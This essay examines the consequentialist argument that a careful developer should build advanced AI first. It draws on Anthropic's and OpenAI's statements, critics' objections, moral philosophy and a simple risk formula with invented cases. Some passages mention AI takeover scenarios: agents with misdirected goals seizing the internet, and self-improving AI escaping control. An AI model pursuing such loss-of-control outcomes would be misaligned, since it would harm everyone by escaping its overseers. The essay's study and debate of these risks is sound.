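# The consequentialist case for the most careful developer building advanced AI first, and how it depends on who would otherwise build it

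## The argument and who makes it

Some AI companies describe advanced AI as dangerous but defend building it on the consequentialist grounds that the outcome will be better if the most careful developer builds it first. Defenders of this argument believe that AI much more capable than today's could end in catastrophe, meaning that humans lose control of it or that it does comparable large-scale, irreversible harm. They also believe that someone will build such AI whatever any one company decides. They conclude that a developer more cautious than its rivals does more good by building the technology than by standing aside.

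Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is the best-known case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), its chief executive, Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents with misdirected goals might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and urged the industry to slow down. In early November, ABC News reported one group's estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). On 19 November the company sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion, a record according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

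In *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document that Anthropic uses in training its models, Askell and Carlsmith admit that the company is in a "peculiar position" because it develops a technology that it believes may be among the most dangerous in history. They call this "a calculated bet", not a contradiction. If powerful AI is "coming regardless", they write, it is better to have safety-focused developers among those building the most capable systems than to leave that work to developers who care less about safety.

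### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not the careful developer takes part.
2. Developers differ in how much care they take over catastrophic risk, and the careful developer takes more than its rivals.
3. The care that the leading developer takes affects how likely a catastrophe is.
4. By taking part, the careful developer does not worsen the race by more than its care improves the outcome.
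5. So the careful developer should take part, and should lead if it can.

The "careful developer" is the one that is more cautious about catastrophic risk than its rivals, or believes itself to be. A developer that is wrong about its own caution will find the argument just as persuasive as one that is right. The "counterfactual developer" is whoever would build the technology first if the careful developer did not take part. Premises 2 and 3 together amount to the claim that a catastrophe is less likely if the careful developer builds first than if the counterfactual developer does. This gap in likelihood is the "safety difference".

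The fourth premise concerns the harm that taking part could do. An extra company at the frontier may make the technology arrive sooner. It may also add to "race pressure", in which competition pushes every developer to go faster or take less care. A defender of the argument can accept both effects and still hold that the safety difference outweighs them, but supporting that claim requires estimating how large each of them is.

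Consequentialism is the view in moral philosophy that whether an act is right depends on how its consequences compare with those of the other available acts. Judging an act this way requires a counterfactual comparison between what happens after it and what would have happened without it.

A coach company plans to run a night service over a snowy mountain pass, and one of its drivers thinks the trip is too dangerous. If she refuses, the dispatcher will call the next driver on the list, who drives faster and sleeps less. Considered alone, her decision to drive exposes forty passengers to avoidable danger, but it makes them safer than they would be with the other driver. This comparison depends on what the company and the other drivers would do without her. If no other driver is free, her refusal cancels the trip. If the replacement can't arrive until morning, the trip will be safer because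 the ploughs will have cleared the road. If the company can sell winter night tickets only by advertising a driver with her record, her willingness to drive is part of the reason the passengers are in danger. She may also be a worse driver than she thinks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) makes a comparison of this kind when he states Anthropic's founding aim, which was to lower the overall risk from AI relative to a world without the company. That is the right comparison for judging the decision to found Anthropic, but it is less useful for judging what the company should do now, because its models, methods and effect on its rivals already exist and stopping would not remove them. A company deciding today has to compare carrying on with stopping, slowing down, or staying in business behind the frontier. Askell and Carlsmith pose the choice more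 narrowly, as taking part in AI development or abstaining from it.

### Building first, or being at the frontier

People who make the argument mean different things by "leading". In what can be called the first-to-build version, the careful developer must build powerful AI before a careless one does. In the influence version, it only has to be at or near the frontier, because from there it can change how other developers behave.

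A researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 said his colleagues believed the first-to-build version of the argument. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would act as responsibly. He thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was behaving responsibly. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, which names him as Coxon, describes a more specific complaint. He did not believe that Anthropic was cutting corners on safety at the time, but he feared that competition could eventually push even a safety-conscious company to accept greater risks rather than fall behind. If he is right, premise 2 could be true when a developer enters the race but no longer true when it builds advanced AI.

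Amodei rejects this account of the strategy. Anthropic calls its approach the "race to the top", in which a leading company draws its rivals towards safer practices by example and through market incentives. He writes in the November essay that this does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe ...". He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. In his view, a careful company can publish safety methods for others to adopt, set practices that rivals feel pressure to match, and give the public the analysis it needs to oversee the industry.

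A developer following the first-to-build version gains little from coming second, so it has reason to move as fast as it can, at least until it is clearly ahead. It also needs a "lead", meaning time before its nearest rival catches up, and something useful to do with that time. A developer following the influence version can succeed even if it comes second, but its care achieves little unless its rivals respond to it.

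In practice the versions are harder to separate. Amodei grants that the race to the top works better for the company in front, which has more influence over the others, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension and says that Anthropic has navigated it imperfectly. In a footnote he adds that the approach still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in order to run the race to the top as well, and that it draws other companies into both races. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade, and an unnecessary one if a company can have the same kind of influence from second place. If a company can have influence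 without leading, only the additional influence that leading brings can justify the lead, and Amodei does not estimate how much that is.

*Claude's Constitution* fits the influence version better, since Askell and Carlsmith write of safety-focused labs, in the plural, "at the frontier". Readers still interpret it as the other version. Mowshowitz, for example, summarises the passage in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* as saying that Anthropic must build powerful AI first, and in the right way.

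Amodei still applies the first-to-build version of the argument to countries. In the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In September he had written that declining to build the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". So his view of who would otherwise build AI depends on which point he is making. His case for Anthropic setting an example concerns other American companies, which might copy it, while his case against anyone halting concerns foreign governments, which he does not suggest will follow Anthropic's example.

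The two 2026 essays also add to the older theory of change. Amodei now thinks that careful building is not enough at the present speed, because AI has begun to do much of the work of building its successors and could advance faster than its makers' ability to understand it. He proposes "pacing", in which companies continue training but take enough time to make their models safe. He argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step of his plan, which gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The later steps need agreement among companies in democratic countries and then between governments, including China's, and in November he added an outline of legislation to support them. On this account, a company's leading position is justified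 partly by its asking for rules that would bind it along with everyone else.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely, which would mean premise 3 had failed. He makes no such promise about premise 4, which would require Anthropic to stop, or at least fall back, if it found that its presence speeds up the race more than its example improves it.

### OpenAI in 2015, Anthropic in 2023

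The reasoning is older than Anthropic. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. His answer, in the email collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation". The email contains both premise 1 and the first-to-build version of the argument. It also contains a form of premise 2, though Altman did not explain why Google should not be first.

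A month later he proposed that the new laboratory should aim to create the first general AI, treat safety as "a first-class requirement", and leave hard decisions about the technology's use to a board of five. By November the plan, described in an email OpenAI has since published, required the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In February 2016 Musk gave a reason for wanting to be first, writing that a victory for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His concern was who would hold power, not whether OpenAI's engineers would make fewer mistakes than DeepMind's.

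The correspondence also contains some early evidence on premise 4. On the day OpenAI launched publicly in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole staff, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk advised his colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and asked for "a high sense of urgency". Bidding for researchers is very different from neglecting safety. But Musk's advice is risky for anyone relying on this argument, because a developer that habitually overestimates its rivals will also overestimate how soon they would build the technology without it.

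OpenAI later became one of the rivals Anthropic contrasts itself with. Members of Anthropic's founding team had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, before leaving to start the company. Each new laboratory may have been right to think itself more careful than the last, but each time people acted on the argument by founding one, the field gained another well-funded competitor.

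In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic based its case mainly on the needs of safety research and said little about being first. It argued that large models differ in kind from small ones, and that some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. In its view, some safety methods work only on large models, and if such models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need to work with them to prove it. Much of this research is impossible for outsiders who can only send queries to another company's model, so a safety-minded organisation has to train its own. This argument supports being close to the frontier but gives no particular reason to lead it. Anthropic seems to have acted on this reasoning at first. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research rather than releasing it, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude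 and the best public models had narrowed. The company also acknowledged "a difficult trade-off", since safety research could hasten the arrival of dangerous systems.

Anthropic said in the same document that it did not know how hard the safety problem is, which bears on premise 3. It described three possibilities. If existing techniques nearly suffice, a catastrophe is unlikely and the stakes of anything Anthropic does are "much lower". If the problem is close to unsolvable, no developer should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic should gather the evidence and warn others. Which developer leads matters much only in the intermediate case, where safety is achievable with a great deal of effort. The safety difference therefore depends on the problem as well as on the companies, and it shrinks towards zero if the problem is very easy or so hard that the most careful developer would fail too.

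### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and Hiscott and the centre's director, Hendrycks, counted more than 1,000 names within a week. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre fairly called the signatories a "rare coalition". They include Judea Pearl, the computer scientist; Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US; Guillaume Verdon, known for urging faster AI development; and several moral philosophers, among them Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton. People who want AI stopped and people who want it sooner are unlikely to agree on what should replace Anthropic at the frontier. Their joint statement is good evidence that the company's defence of itself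 is contested, but it does little to show which part of that defence is wrong.

The signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". This challenges premise 2, since a developer that only looks more careful offers no safety advantage. They also write that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". This attributes to the company the first-to-build version of the argument, which Amodei disowned later that month. It also treats Anthropic as a cause of the race, which counts against premise 4. The signatories object to the power the company would gain as well, warning that self-improving AI "could concentrate power" as well as escape control. A developer's caution does little to prevent concentration of power if that developer ends up holding the power, so this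 objection challenges premise 3. Their closing phrase, about a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good", is aimed at the consequentialist form of the defence itself.

The signatories do not mention premise 1 or say who would build the technology, or when, if Anthropic stopped. A reader could accept every accusation and still think the world is slightly safer with Anthropic in it because the alternatives are worse.

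The political scientist Dave Karpf disputes the first premise. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because technologies develop towards money and regulation changes where the money is. Defenders of the argument can agree with him up to a point, since they need to show only that other developers would carry on if one company withdrew, and that may be true even where governments could stop them all. But if laws can change what every company builds, the careful developer could put its money and standing to use without building at the frontier, and its defenders have to compare building with the best it could achieve by other means.

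## "Someone else would do it anyway" as a moral reason

Every version of the careful developer's defence depends on what others would do if it stood aside. Moral philosophers debated whether that can excuse an act long before AI companies existed. The usual starting point is a case from Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. In that book, J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the kind of consequentialism that judges acts by the well-being they bring about, and Bernard Williams attacks it.

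### George the chemist

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is struggling to find work. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses. He also knows that the job would then go to a man without scruples, who would probably pursue the research more zealously.

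A utilitarian thinks George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly with him in the post. George would feel bad about it, but Williams argues that a strict utilitarian should ignore that feeling, because on utilitarian principles it is irrational to feel bad about doing the right thing. Williams also dismisses the precedent effect, the possibility that other people might follow George's example, because George is too obscure for anyone to copy.

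Williams says that the precedent effect depends on how public the act is and on the standing of the person who does it. A well-known AI company that builds a technology it calls dangerous may therefore persuade others that thinking themselves careful is reason enough to start. Williams adds that this kind of imitation always involves a confusion, since people whose situation really matched the first agent's would be right to do the same. But he thinks confused imitation still happens, and that anyone weighing consequences has to count it.

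Williams's deeper objection is about responsibility. He argues that consequentialists accept a strong doctrine of "negative responsibility", under which someone who holds back, knowing that a worse outcome will follow, is responsible for that outcome even when it consists of what somebody else does. In his second case, Jim, a traveller in South America, comes across a captain who is about to have twenty Indians shot. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim will shoot one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams grants that the deaths would in some sense be the outcome of Jim's refusal, but denies that Jim would have made them happen. The captain has intentions of his own, so he would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". A critic can say the same of an AI company that claims its rivals leave it no choice.

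Williams also thinks that utilitarianism damages a person's integrity, the connection between people's actions and the commitments they have built their lives around. Opposition to chemical weapons is one of George's commitments. The utilitarian counts the satisfaction George would get from honouring it, finds that other things outweigh that satisfaction, and expects him to set the commitment aside. Other people's plans then determine what George does, and Williams sees no limit to how far this can go.

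This objection applies more easily to individual engineers than to companies. Anthropic's founders never opposed AI as George opposed chemical weapons, so they betray no such commitment by building it. But the point about other people's plans also applies to companies. A developer that justifies its conduct by what its rivals would otherwise do lets the least careful of them set its pace. When they speed up, it has to speed up to keep its position, and the same reasoning will justify each step. Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, feared something similar.

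Consequentialists usually reply that George's refusal harms other people. The zealous chemist would make better weapons sooner, and George's clear conscience would do nothing for their victims. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, offers a subtler reply. He grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but argues that some commitments rest on a mistake. A campaigner may loathe the idea of working for an oil company because people who do so usually harm the environment. If she could do more for the climate from inside, her deeper commitment to protecting the environment is a reason to take the job, and integrity requires her to revise her opposition to working there. MacAskill's real-life example is Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated to pay for Marx's research and printing. Engels is an imperfect model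 for an AI developer, because one more employee at one firm did little to strengthen capitalism, while a frontier developer builds the technology it fears.

### Replaceable workers and replaceable companies

MacAskill's paper is the fullest defence of reasoning from replaceability. For example, a doctor called Sophie could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turns the job down, someone slightly less good will take it and save nine. By taking the job, Sophie therefore saves one extra life a week, not ten.

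MacAskill then applies this reasoning to harmful jobs. If Sophie became an engineer at a petrochemical company and gave much of her salary away, she would make the victims of climate change worse off only if the company emitted more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement. There is no reason to expect that, and she might even reduce emissions. MacAskill concludes that the harm the company does gives her no reason to refuse the job. He compares her to Jim, who makes nobody worse off by shooting a man who would have died anyway. Williams himself thought the utilitarian was "probably right" about Jim, but objected that utilitarians make the answer look too easy.

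On this reasoning, a replaceable developer does nothing wrong by building dangerous AI if the world faces no more risk as a result, and it does good if the world faces less. Anthropic's defenders believe roughly this. But the oil company employs one engineer whether or not Sophie takes the job, and George keeps the zealous chemist out of the laboratory by taking his. A new AI company adds a laboratory and leaves the others running. OpenAI and Google carried on when Anthropic arrived, so Anthropic's founders could not assume that their care would replace someone else's carelessness. It could do so only if their company reached powerful AI first or changed how the others behaved.

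MacAskill's other historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. People admire him partly because he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than anyone else in his position would have. George would likewise help by doing his job with less zeal. A further difficulty is that a frontier developer can't do this, because it has to keep up with its rivals to have either a lead or much influence. It therefore has to be as good as they are at building AI and better at making it safe.

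The counterfactual is also harder to work out than it looks. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) criticised comparing a worker only with their direct replacement, because the replacement leaves another job for someone else to fill, and the effects continue down the chain. 80,000 Hours, which Todd and MacAskill helped to found to give career advice to people who want to do good, retreated further in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), warning that being confident in such arguments usually takes much more detailed analysis. The warning was about the claim that a replaceable worker achieves little, but the claim that a replaceable worker does little harm depends on the same counterfactual.

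For an AI company, the chain includes its staff. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that he felt worse about the AI landscape when he imagined it without Anthropic. He added that anyone who imagines this should also imagine what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. Some might have made OpenAI or Google more careful, and others might have sped them up.

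MacAskill also admits that people can lose their ideals among colleagues who don't share them. He suggests declaring one's intentions publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or signing a legally binding deed. A company's published safety commitments resemble the public declaration, and they work only if breaking them would hurt the company.

### What people do together

Two philosophers writing before MacAskill showed that asking what difference one person or company makes can be the wrong question. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, observed that most people don't take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, but that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it hard to dispute. He treated it as one of several excuses that play down the importance of a single act, and he distinguished cases by how the harm adds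 up.

Some outcomes either happen or don't, and one more vote for a candidate winning by a landslide doesn't change the result. Other outcomes are harms that build up in amounts too small to notice one at a time. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred baked beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, so each bandit can say that he harmed nobody, yet the village goes hungry. Under Glover's "principle of divisibility", each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

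An AI race contains both kinds of outcome. If four companies are about to build powerful AI, a fifth will hardly affect whether it arrives. Race pressure is more like the beans in Glover's example. A new company might hire away a few researchers or lead a rival to cut a week of testing, and each effect might be too small to measure. A developer can truthfully say that someone else would build the technology and still have to justify its share of the pressure. Glover also discussed what the lecture notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (Pomona College, 2021) call "spirals", in which an act that seems to make no difference does make one. A company starts a spiral if its example leads another company to join the race.

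According to the same notes, Glover discussed Williams's integrity argument as "the Solzhenitsyn principle", after the novelist's view that a brave person lets the lie come into the world, but not through him. A developer that stands aside for this reason avoids building a dangerous technology itself, but if the consequentialist comparison is right, it leaves everyone else in slightly more danger.

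In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) starts with a case that supports MacAskill's view. Flood water threatens a hundred trapped miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Three are already on their way. A fourth could join them, but a fifth will if she doesn't, and the fourth could instead save ten other people on her own. If she joins, she might credit herself with a quarter of the hundred lives. Parfit thinks this is bad moral arithmetic, because the miners will live either way, and that she should save the ten.

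The same reasoning fails when two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Each gunman can say that the victim would have died anyway, so if all that matters is the difference each one made, neither harmed him. Parfit's answer is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm by itself. The people who together do the harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently.

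If powerful AI causes a catastrophe, and any of several companies would have built it, each can say, like the gunmen, that the harm would have happened anyway. A careful developer will object that, unlike the gunmen, it is trying to reduce the danger. Another of Parfit's cases gives this objection some support. X has tricked a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save somebody else by an act that would also kill the poisoned man at once, as a side effect, and Parfit thinks Y should do it. Y would have left the man alone if X had not poisoned him. So X alone could have prevented the death, and Y does not belong to the group that harmed him.

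Y's innocence depends on what Y would have done without X. A developer can use the same defence if it would refrain from building dangerous AI whenever its rivals refrained too. A developer that would build it anyway, for the profits or the medical benefits, is in the same position as the gunmen, even if it is the most careful one. It is unclear whether Anthropic passes this test. Amodei wants the industry to slow down together, but he has also written that declining to build AI could deprive humanity of its benefits.

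A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a research centre for practical ethics, raises the group problem against MacAskill. It quotes Allen, who claims more than three decades on Wall Street, as saying that to undo the harm they had caused, everyone in the mortgage securitisation industry would have to give charity "More than they have ever made." Yet each of them could have argued that someone else would have done the job anyway. Similarly, each AI company could do safety research that seemed to make up for its own part in the race, while the industry as a whole did more damage than the research could repair. Kagan (2011) describes the general pattern, in which many people's acts are bad overall even though no single person's act seems to make a difference.

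### When every entrant reasons the same way

The reasoning can also fail when everyone means well but some misjudge the facts. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members care only about the common good. Any member can launch an initiative that affects everyone, and each independently estimates its value. If the true value is negative, one member who wrongly thinks it positive is enough for the initiative to go ahead.

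In their model, each person's estimate is the true value V plus a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The chance that at least one of N people wrongly goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody makes it rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. The harm comes from letting the most optimistic person decide, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

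One of their historical examples closely resembles the careful developer's position. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he thought it likely that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, but left after deciding that he had overestimated the threat from Germany, the counterfactual developer, and underestimated the chance that the United States, on his own side, would use the weapon offensively.

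The model doesn't fit an AI race exactly, because Bostrom and his colleagues assume that the initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, while the careful developer argues that it matters who builds AI. Their analysis applies most directly to the first decision to build the technology, when one optimistic group is enough to begin a race. For companies that join later, the estimate most likely to be wrong is that of their own caution, because the people who found laboratories will tend to be those who rate their own caution most highly, whether or not they are right.

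In an invented example, one company is already building powerful AI, and other people are considering whether to found rivals. Every developer actually carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Each newcomer judges the others' risk correctly but believes its own is 12%. Each new entry also adds one percentage point to everyone's risk through race pressure. Every company is equally likely to be first, so the overall risk is the average across the companies.

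The first newcomer expects its entry to add one percentage point to each company's risk, raising the existing company's from 20% to 21% and its own from the 12% it imagines to 13%. The average is 17%, so it expects to cut the overall risk by three points. Later newcomers reason in the same way.

| Newcomer | Risk before it enters | Its rivals' risk afterwards | Its own risk, as it sees it | Overall risk it expects | Actual overall risk |
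|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 21% | 13% | 17% | 21% |
| Second | 21% | 22% | 14% | 19.3% | 22% |
| Third | 22% | 23% | 15% | 21% | 23% |

All three think they have made the world safer, but together they have raised the risk from 20% to 23%. On the same assumptions, the fourth, fifth and sixth newcomers would also expect to help. The seventh would be the first to expect to make no difference, and by then the actual risk would be 26%.

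If the newcomers were right about themselves and each really did start at 12%, the first would cut the overall risk to 17%, as it expected, and the second would cut it slightly further, to 16.7%. The third would raise it back to 17%, because two of the three existing companies would already be careful by then, and another careful one would add too little to offset the extra competition.

One of the corrections Bostrom and colleagues suggest for the unilateralist's curse is to ask what the initiative is worth assuming that one's own estimate is the highest in the group. In a version of their model where people have no prior reason to expect the initiative to be good or bad, each person should act only if their estimate exceeds a threshold, which is 0.54 in a group of two and 1 in a group of four. The founder of an AI company could make a similar adjustment by asking how many earlier founders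 were equally sure of their own caution.

They also propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. These people might hold a majority vote, or act only if they think they would win one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar the next year produced guidelines. But it is hard to decide who should vote. A poll of those able to build powerful AI would leave out people who never tried because they thought it was a bad idea.

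Daniel Ellsberg is a good counterexample to any general rule of conformity. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, goes further, defending unilateral action in general. Bostrom and his colleagues reply that acting alone may look better in hindsight than it was, because its successes are easier to remember than its failures. The principle of conformity can also count against a developer that stops, since Bostrom and his colleagues apply it to anyone who can spoil a good joint project by staying out. However, one company leaving an AI race would not usually end the race.

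Some philosophers think each developer should follow the policy it wants everyone in its position to follow. The race then looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by continuing but all would do better if they all stopped. On this view, a developer that wants everyone to stop should stop. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion for Anthropic because he thinks some of the other companies would continue whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic is not choosing on their behalf. His answer is weaker against a proposal that only the companies worried about catastrophe should hold back. Their choices may well be linked, because they have all accepted much the same argument for taking part.

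### Risk without consent

Even if the careful developer has estimated the risks correctly, it is exposing billions of people to a danger they have not accepted. Many non-consequentialists think this wrongs those people, and that lowering the total risk does not automatically make it permissible. Surgeons may not kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five others, even though more people would survive. The objection is stronger when the people at risk cannot opt out and the company exposing them profits from it.

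Carlsmith accepts much of this. He puts the chance that the technology Anthropic and others are building will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he writes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He thinks the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify developing superintelligence, and that the only viable justifications rely on the possibility that someone else will develop it anyway.

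This is a lesser-evil defence, which holds that an act that would normally wrong people may be permissible if it prevents something much worse. In the familiar example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it on to a track where it will kill one. MacAskill thinks it is better to divert the trolley, because the bystander reduces an existing threat and does not intend the death. He thinks the same reasoning applies to a company that can foresee harm from its work but does not intend it, and that does less harm than its replacement would.

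The careful developer has a better case than the bystander in one respect. The person on the side track was safe until the bystander acted, whereas an AI catastrophe would threaten much the same people no matter who built the AI. If the developer cuts the risk from 20% to 17%, nearly everyone alive is safer. MacAskill says that all the potential victims of Sophie's oil job would ask her to take it if they were well informed. A defender of Anthropic could say the same about the people its work endangers.

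But that is a guess about what people would say, whereas the villagers in Williams's story understand Jim's situation and beg him to accept the captain's offer. An AI company that infers everyone's consent from its own estimate of the risk has a financial interest in believing that estimate. People might also reject both options and demand that nobody build the technology yet. Bostrom and his colleagues mention the possibility that everyone an initiative affects should have a vote on it. They imagine a case where two of the three parties able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions of other people are opposed.

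An extra company could also make powerful AI arrive sooner, and some people would then face a danger they would otherwise not have lived to see. They are like the person on the side track in the trolley problem. MacAskill notes that people generally give more moral weight to causing a harm than to producing a benefit of the same size. For example, it does not seem right to bomb an arms factory, killing 100 civilians as a side effect, if that saves only 101 others. So a developer that makes some people less safe needs to show that it reduces the total risk by more than a tiny amount.

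A lesser-evil defence also fails if the person relying on it could have avoided both evils. The bystander may not divert the trolley on to someone if there is a working brake within reach. Carlsmith thinks that AI offers a similar way out in principle, because companies and governments could agree, and enforce, that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely. No single company can bring this about alone, but each can choose how much to help.

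### The duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, criticized Anthropic on this point in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He wrote that leaders of AI companies admit there is a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying that they can race more safely than the competition. He was unsure whether that makes building the technology moral, but he was confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to "do everything in your power to change the circumstances".

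Whoever is right about George, anyone who says "I do this only because others would do it worse" admits that it would be better if nobody did it, and so has a reason to want everyone stopped. Jim's attitude would be very odd if he agreed to shoot one man but had no interest in disarming the captain. MacAskill's own argument works only because the rich keep their wealth, and he similarly says he wants a world in which it no longer holds. The developer has a stronger reason than most people to want everyone stopped, because it adds to the pressure it uses as an excuse. It also has evidence and political access that outsiders lack.

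Soares thinks Anthropic is failing in this duty, partly through a lack of candour. In September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If Soares reports the exchange fairly, Amodei missed a chance to tell a large audience why the circumstances need to change. But this was only one interview, and Amodei's two essays that autumn called for a slowdown and legislation.

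Whether that amounts to doing everything in the company's power depends partly on what works. Carlsmith, writing a year earlier, thought Anthropic's warnings might carry unusual weight because of its position in the industry, and concluded that it should use its "crying danger" points wisely. That could justify some restraint in public, but it could also become a permanent excuse for saying less than the company believes, especially while it is selling shares. Carlsmith was wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on its doing good things at serious cost to its business. He thought a time might come when it should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or published safety research, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

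## When the numbers favour taking part

A developer that would drop out of the race if it were doing more harm than good needs a way to tell whether it is. A short formula can help by showing how much safer than its rivals the developer must be to make up for the extra competition it creates and the earlier arrival of the technology.

### The formula

Six quantities go into it.

- **c** is the risk of catastrophe if the careful developer builds powerful AI first.
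- **o** is the risk if another developer builds it first.
- **q** is the chance that the careful developer is first, if it takes part.
- **k** is the proportional rise in rivals' risk from the added competition. If k = 0.1, a rival that would have run a 20% risk runs a 22% risk.
- **d** is the "replacement delay", the number of months by which the technology would arrive later without the careful developer. Its presence brings arrival forward by the same amount.
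- **g** is the proportional fall in risk from each extra month of preparation.

If the careful developer takes part, it comes first with probability q, and somebody else does with probability 1 − q. The risk of catastrophe is

qc + (1 − q)o(1 + k).

If it stays out, the counterfactual developer builds the technology d months later, and people use those months to prepare. Each month multiplies the risk by 1 − g, so the risk is

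o(1 − g)^d.

Taking part makes the world safer when the first figure is smaller than the second. Rearranging the terms gives the condition

q(o − c) > o[1 − (1 − g)^d] + (1 − q)ok.

The left side is the safety difference multiplied by the chance that the careful developer gets to use it. The first term on the right is the safety lost because AI arrives sooner, and the second is the extra risk rivals take because they are racing harder. The values differ between founding a company and keeping one going.

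Dividing both sides by o leaves only the ratio of c to o. A developer whose risk is half its rivals' therefore gets the same answer whether the two risks are 10% and 20% or 1% and 2%. This helps because estimates of the overall risk vary widely. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model around a 75% risk of losing control, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, but notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. People who disagree this widely about the danger could still agree about whether a careful developer reduces it.

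### Some invented cases

Suppose that c is 10%, o is 20% and q is 0.4, and that the careful developer neither speeds up the technology nor makes its rivals less careful. The risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16% if the developer takes part and 20% if it doesn't. The developer is twice as safe as its rivals, but taking part lowers the total risk by only a fifth because a rival will probably still be first.

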